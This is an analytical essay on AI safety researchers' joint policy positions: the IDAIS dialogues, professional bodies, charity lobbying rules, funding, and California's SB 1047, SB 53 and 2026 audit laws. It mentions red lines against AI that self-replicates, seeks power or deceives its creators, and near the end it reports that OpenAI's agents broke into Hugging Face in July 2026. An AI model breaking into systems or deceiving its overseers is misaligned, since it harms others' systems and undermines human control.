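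The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, to bring together scientists from China and the West. Their partners were Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation. The dialogues have no members. Invited participants meet for a few days, and those who agree with the resulting text sign it.

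Nineteen people signed the first statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four of them held posts at Chinese institutions. One, Hadfield, was in a law faculty, and nobody's listed post was in an economics or philosophy department. They asked governments for:

- mandatory registration of models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies
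- monitoring of large data centres and tracking of incidents
- independent audits of frontier developers
- red lines that, if an AI system crosses them, require its immediate shutdown
- public funding for academic and non-profit safety and governance research, in at least the same proportion as the third of AI research budgets that they wanted developers to spend on safety

Casper and colleagues think governments can justify process rules, such as registration and audits, even with limited evidence. The red lines are substantive rules, and developers would have to show regulators, during training and before release, that their most advanced systems won't cross them. Agreeing on something so specific was probably easier because only 19 people had to agree.

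They published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. In the English version, the signatories say they believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese sentence uses 将 (*jiāng*), which normally means "will". The English version asks developers to satisfy regulators, while the Chinese version refers to getting regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. These could be loose translations. But some signatories would presumably accept "may" and not "will", and an official in Beijing reading the Chinese version sees a slightly stronger claim than an official in London reading the English one.

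Three more dialogues followed, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Beijing, the scientists specified red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power or deceive its creators. In Venice, they turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to prepare for emergencies, support AI safety institutes and fund research on how to verify safety claims independently. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards.

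The dialogues show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific measures. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese or Western scientists generally think, because the conveners could invite people who were likely to agree. The dialogues also overlap with IASEAI, since Russell and five members of its steering committee (Bengio, Hadfield, Yao, Zhang and Max Tegmark) signed the first statement.

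### Working groups and professional bodies

Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, convenes the AI Policy and Governance Working Group there. Its participants come from universities, civil society and industry. In June 2023, it responded to the US Commerce Department's request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Such a group can answer a technical question in a few weeks, but it represents only its participants.

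The Academic Alliance for AI Policy draws on American universities. Its committees have at most seven individual members each, and academics who want to join one need the directors' approval. One committee handles outreach to policymakers and another raises money.

The American Bar Association's House of Delegates, made up largely of representatives of state and local bar associations, votes on the association's policies. In February 2023, it adopted Resolution 604, which urges legislatures and agencies to follow three principles when they regulate AI: people should keep authority over AI systems, organisations should be accountable for the harm their systems cause, and developers should document their key decisions so that others can trace them. The association therefore had a formal position on AI before the pause letter appeared, though the resolution does not mention extinction.

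Under its charter, the American Economic Association takes no partisan attitude and does not commit its members to any position on practical economic questions. This protects economists who disagree with the majority. It also means that economists who want to warn governments about AI have to organise themselves, as four of them did with "We Must Act Now".

### Votes, boards and signatures

Most of these bodies authorise a position in one of three ways, or a mixture of them. A members' vote gives the clearest mandate. The bylaws of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) give every regular member one vote on any question put to the membership, but student members have none. Many safety researchers are students, so a similar rule at IASEAI would leave some researchers without a vote.

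Low turnout could also let the association announce a comfortable majority with the support of few members. If 20% of 2,000 members voted on a proposal and 60% of those voters supported it, the majority would be 240 people, or 12% of the membership. Voting on several linked claims could also produce the contradictions that List and Pettit described.

A board or council can settle a text in a week and keep it consistent. It can also negotiate with a legislature when a draft changes, which 2,000 people can't do. But the organisation's members who disagree may learn of the position from the news, and can then only complain or leave. IASEAI seems to work mostly this way, so governments should read its positions as those of its leaders unless it publishes evidence of what members think.

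Individual signatures suit academics who guard their independence, because nobody has to speak for anyone else. However, a list of signatories doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign.

IASEAI's Council could combine these methods by drafting a position, polling the members and publishing the turnout, the result and the main objections with the text. When a question concerns law or economics, it could report the lawyers' or economists' answers separately. A legislator would then know, for instance, that 80% of members supported mandatory testing but only half of the lawyers thought the draft was enforceable. This would take a few weeks longer than a board decision but give the legislator much more information.

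### What American charities may say about a bill

Tax law also limits what some of these bodies can say. In the United States, section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts charities from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, a charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work, and it may not support or oppose candidates for office.

Because "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose a fixed limit on lobbying expenditure instead, under section 501(h). They may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual budget for charitable purposes on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million:

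| Annual charitable spending | Most it may spend on lobbying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying limit on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it does so persistently and by a wide margin.

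Lobbying here generally requires a view on specific legislation, which can include a proposal that nobody has introduced yet. A letter asking senators to vote for a bill would count. A charity is not lobbying when it says that AI might cause human extinction, publishes a fair and full analysis of a bill, answers a legislative committee's written request for advice, or comments on an agency's proposed rule. The Princeton group's response to the Commerce Department was therefore not lobbying.

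A tax makes lobbying prohibitively expensive for private foundations, though they can give general support to charities that lobby. Organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without a fixed limit, but their donors can't deduct the gifts. Some charities set up a separate 501(c)(4) organisation. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, has the CAIS Action Fund.

These rules give charities one more reason to prefer reports and general statements to positions on bills. But they are a poor excuse for complete silence, since a charity with a $2 million budget could pay at least one full-time lobbyist and stay within its limit.

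### Does money decide who is heard?

Critics often accuse AI companies of buying influence over the bodies meant to scrutinise them. In *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium*, the AI Now Institute warns against letting AI firms write their own rules. It argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as none, because it makes the industry's behaviour look legitimate.

The Partnership on AI is easy to criticise for corporate influence, since Amazon, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft were among its founders in 2016. It now has over a hundred partners, and it has appointed board members from Microsoft and Capital One as well as from the civil liberties group ACLU, the Ford Foundation and two universities. It has also set up a council of researchers to support its independence, but it describes the council as an internal adviser, so the council may not have the power to stop a company's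 influence even if it objects.

Company employees also helped to set up IASEAI, which later called for binding standards. This suggests that they didn't stop the association from making a demand that companies might dislike, though large companies can sometimes cope with binding rules more easily than their smaller competitors.

The opposite charge is that a few rich donors who worry about extinction have made that concern more prominent than it would otherwise be. The sums are large for an academic field. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded Russell's centre at Berkeley about $5.6 million in 2016 and $11.4 million in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and whose president is Tegmark, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. The institute says the gift was unconditional. Buterin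 may well have no say in how it spends the money, but he chose an organisation whose views were already public, and the gift helped it promote them.

Fathom, an American non-profit that reposted the Forbes article about the Paris conference, says philanthropists fund it and it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI companies. This addresses the criticism about companies but not the one about donors. An organisation could address both by publishing who funds it, how much they give and on what conditions, as Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to do.

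Industry can also spend on elections, which charities can't. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes what it sees as excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A charity that uses the fixed limit must keep its annual lobbying spending below a hundredth of that amount. Safety organisations may have unusually large budgets for research and public statements and still be outspent when legislators run for re-election.

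Some groups are absent or underrepresented for reasons other than money. Some researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues said that safety groups dominate the venues the two fields share. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* notes that leading AI vendors attended the 2025 meeting but the businesses buying their systems were "conspicuously absent". A hospital or a bank could have told the researchers which safety documents it already asks vendors for and which ones vendors refuse to provide.

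## What happened when researchers took opposite sides on a law?

In August 2024, some of the world's best-known AI researchers campaigned on opposite sides of a California bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, while Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and two others to lead a group of experts. A year later, he signed a milder law by Wiener.

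### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it already included a version of marginal risk.

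A developer of such a model would have had to:

- secure the model against theft and misuse before training it, and be able to shut it down
- write a safety plan, follow it and publish it with sensitive details removed
- test whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests
- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
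- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report serious dangers without retaliation

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

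A court could have compared a developer's safety plan with those of similar developers to decide whether it had taken reasonable care, a power that Casper and colleagues wanted courts to have. Most of the other duties also regulated process, but the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was substantive. Developers didn't need permission to release a model, though a court might later decide that the release had been illegal.

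### Law, forecasts and values

On 6 August, Fortune published Li's *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). A day later, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig sent state leaders their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Bengio then answered Li in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024).

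Their main arguments concern different kinds of question:

| Argument | Made by | Kind of dispute | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers would be liable whenever someone misused their models | Li | Law | The bill's text |
| A mandatory "kill switch" would threaten open-source programs that others build on | Li | Law, then forecast | The text, then how developers respond to it |
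| The bill covers only models too expensive for nearly all startups | Supporters | Fact | Training costs |
| Developers would become defensive and share less | Li | Forecast | What they do under a similar law |
| Companies would not leave California | Supporters | Forecast | What they do under a similar law |
| Catastrophic risks could emerge within years | Supporters | Forecast | Time, and better tests |
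| The bill ignores bias and deepfakes | Li | Values | Nothing in the text, since both sides could agree that it does |
| Companies should not grade their own homework | Bengio | Values, and partly fact | Evidence of how well companies assess themselves |

The bill's text resolves part of the legal dispute. In the version that passed, the shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to delete a program a student downloaded. Bengio said the drafters had included this exception for open-source developers. The bill also required the attorney general to show that a developer had broken one of its rules, and misuse by a customer was not enough on its own. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus similarly objected that Li's account of the bill did not match his understanding of its requirements.

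Li's concern about open-source AI still had some basis in the bill's text. The bill required a developer to consider, before releasing a model, whether modified copies could cause critical harm, but a developer can't control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. Bengio acknowledged that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Nobody could know from the text whether the bill would lead large companies to stop releasing such models. If it had, small companies that build on them would have suffered, even though the bill did not apply to those companies directly.

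The four professors called the bill "remarkably light-touch", which is fair compared with a licensing system. They also argued that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should not object to being held accountable for reducing them. This doesn't follow, because a company certain that its model was harmless would still have to pay for tests and an annual audit.

They also predicted that the mistake of rejecting the bill would become "even more evident within a year". By mid-2025, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. That supports their claim that the risks were growing, but not the stronger claim that SB 1047 would have been the right response.

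The complaint about bias and deepfakes is harder to assess. A law on catastrophic harm doesn't prevent a legislature from also regulating deepfakes, and California passed several bills on existing harms that year. But legislators have limited time, and someone who thinks discrimination matters more than a possible cyberattack has a reason to object if they address cyberattacks first.

Researchers could also support the bill without settling all of this. More than 70 academics did so, according to the sponsors' count in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. The signatories of an *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said they differed on the bill and the risks but all wanted it to become law. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, and it produced support for a specific bill rather than a vague principle.

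### Who else was involved

Both sides had political allies. A note below Bengio's article discloses that Senator Scott Wiener's office facilitated it. His office said the bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California.

Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Li's bio beside her article calls her a computer scientist and doesn't mention the company. The bill was unlikely to cover World Labs soon, because reaching its threshold would have required spending over 40% of the $230 million on training a single model, but readers should still have known about the company.

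The California Chamber of Commerce found Li's argument useful and summarised her article for its members the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. According to Fortune (2024), eight members of Congress also urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill and sided with Li. The same article mentions that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress, so her opposition may not have been entirely about AI.

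Legislators quoted research selectively too. A letter from the House Science Committee Democrats opposing the bill cites a 2023 study suggesting that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities as they grow come from how researchers score the tests. That is a good reason to doubt claims about sudden jumps, but a model could also become dangerous gradually.

Companies and their employees sometimes disagreed too. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that staff at leading AI companies had signed a statement supporting the bill, while OpenAI opposed it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that this bill was not one of them.

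### Why the governor vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that a law for California alone might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. His objections were to the design of this bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous.
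- It could therefore give the public a false sense of security.
- It ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model faced strict rules even for basic tasks.
- It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom's point about smaller models is a forecast, and his point about high-risk settings is mostly a judgement about how to design a law. Li had also objected to the threshold, but she feared that it would eventually cover universities. Newsom's worry about small models would support regulating more developers, so he didn't simply adopt Li's case when he vetoed the bill, even though she had wanted the same result.

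The governor also wrote that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He had presumably thought about what those companies wanted, whatever other reasons he gave.

### The expert group

Newsom asked Li to lead a group of experts with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described their task, in almost the same words as the veto message, as a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading.

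The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. At least five of its 23 contributors (Li, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song) had helped write the September 2024 text that called for a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy. The group also sent a draft to 24 named reviewers, including Bengio and Lessig from the other side. Narayanan and Ion Stoica, another author of the 2024 text, reviewed it too.

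At least eight reviewers worked at law schools, so lawyers had a larger role than on the UN's AI panel. No reviewer was listed under an economics or philosophy department, although the group got some early feedback from economists. The group left AI's effects on jobs out of the report, so the lack of economists mattered less. The report lists only Stanford as Li and Liang's affiliation, repeating the omission that Casper and colleagues had criticised in the 2024 text.

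The group relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, for the basic facts about capabilities and risks. So an opponent of SB 1047 co-led a policy report that took its account of the science from a panel led by one of the bill's main supporters. The two could share an assessment of the evidence because it didn't recommend a particular bill.

The group also compared AI with the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels, and argued that governments could use simulations and tests as evidence, as well as records of past harm. Its members noted that people don't need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and AI has no comparable theory.

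The report doesn't argue for or against any particular law. Its advice covers three main subjects.

The group wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, tests before release, and effects after release. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for their models' effects. The group also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It suggested that whistleblower protection might cover more than illegal conduct, because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

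The state should collect reports of harm after release. Reporting could be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The group recommended starting with a narrow definition of what to report, so that officials don't miss serious cases among thousands of trivial ones.

Lawmakers should choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule, and revise it as the technology changes. They could base it on the size of the company, the cost of training, the model's test results or the number of people affected. A developer can estimate the cost before training begins, but it learns the test results only after building the model and the number of people affected only after releasing it. A duty that begins before training therefore can't depend on the model's test results, although Newsom had wanted rules based on actual risk.

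### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing power. In July, about three weeks after the expert report appeared, he expanded it to include published safety plans and incident reports, and credited the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
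|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Fit the threshold to the purpose, and update it | More than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties apply only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Publish safety and security practices | Large developers must write, follow and publish it |
| Risky models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No specific ban proposed | No ban; developers publish a report with each new model |
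| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not among its main principles | Not required |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Encourage and protect independent testing | No audit required |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public may report too |
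| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of training costs, then 30% | No amount proposed | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules but dropped the rules that could have stopped a model's release. It also dropped the general duty of reasonable care, under which a court would have compared one developer's precautions with another's. If the developer of a $100 million model breaks the rules and causes serious harm, the maximum fine per violation is a tenth of the maximum in SB 1047.

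The new law still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, although Newsom had criticized this approach. He may have changed his mind, or he may have cared less about an imperfect threshold once it only determined who had to disclose information.

Li had opposed SB 1047, Wiener's previous bill, but she, Cuéllar and Chayes said in the governor's announcement that SB 53 moved California towards the principles in their report. Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. Anthropic, which had supported SB 1047 only cautiously after amendments, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. SB 53 left out the release ban and the audits, so this support did not require Li and Bengio to agree about them.

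### Did the expert report make the difference?

The timing and content of Wiener's changes to SB 53 are good evidence that the expert report influenced the bill. Unlike with most open letters, an earlier draft is available to compare with the final text. It is much harder to say whether California has the law because of the report.

SB 53 also required less of developers. Many large developers had already published safety plans, so a law requiring those plans changed little for them. They had more reason to fight a bill that could make a release illegal. If the legislature had sent Newsom the text of SB 53 in 2024, he might have signed it without any expert group.

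President Biden's executive order on AI was also no longer in force, which made it harder to argue that California should leave the matter to the federal government. Senator Scott Wiener knew from the previous year which provisions companies would fight. After the veto, his office said the debate had forced major AI labs to be specific about the protections they could offer. If so, the failed bill may have helped the later one pass.

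Newsom may also have had political reasons for consulting experts, as Haas's account would suggest. He had just vetoed a bill he called well-intentioned, and appointing a prominent opponent of it as one of the group's leaders made the group unlikely to recommend the same bill again. But he could hardly have controlled the details of the group's report, which gave the legislature good arguments for transparency rules that companies might have preferred to avoid.

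This case is better evidence of what a joint position can contain than of how much influence it has. Researchers who took opposite sides on SB 1047 could contribute to the same account of what governments need to know. Nobody asked them to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release, and the group's report doesn't show that they could have.

### Audits return in 2026

SB 1047 included outside audits, but SB 53 did not. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which address audits in a different way. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, SB 813 lets the state accredit independent organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405 requires everyone who sells certain AI audits to register from 2029. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or take a case in which they have a financial interest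 that could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement.

Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, though they may want one because it can help reduce their legal liability for harm. Companies have less reason to resist this approach than the mandatory audits in SB 1047, but a developer with something to hide can decline to be audited.

Many of the same researchers supported the idea. In *The merits of SB 813*, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called an earlier version of the bill "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". Russell, Lessig and Gillian Hadfield also signed. So did Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, which meant the bill had support beyond the people who had backed SB 1047.

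It is unclear whether their support was decisive. In La Nación's *las leyes en California que regulan el uso de la IA*, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, says it put into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts, and Newsom refers to concerns raised by recent incidents. The letter was already public by May 2025, more than a year before Newsom signed the bill, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only in July 2026. The break-in may therefore explain the timing better than the letter does, although California's legislature works in two-year sessions and often takes that long over a bill. There is even less reason to credit companies, since a voluntary scheme could suit them without their having got it passed.

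The California group noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were also considering bills that combined published safety plans with annual outside audits. Those bills were closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was, which suggests that a stricter law than SB 53 was politically possible.

Company opposition did not always stop a law in 2026 either. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes SB 947, which prevents employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. California's labour federation sponsored it, and the chamber of commerce that had promoted Li's article led the opposition. Newsom signed it on 30 September, the last day he could. Unions' voting members may matter more to a governor than a list of professors.

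Newsom's own political position had changed since the veto. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that he leaves office in January, has not ruled out running for president, and sharply criticised President Trump for the lack of federal AI laws. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that he also called for national rules that match the urgency of the moment. A Democrat with national ambitions could gain more from regulating AI in 2026 than in 2024, even if every expert's advice had stayed the same.

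On 18 September, he ordered the state to bring forward parts of the new audit laws by about a year and convened another expert group to recommend stronger safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing accredited auditors inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Li warned in 2024 that such a switch would devastate the open-source community. The new group could avoid repeating much of that argument by saying at the start whether the switch would apply to models others have already downloaded.
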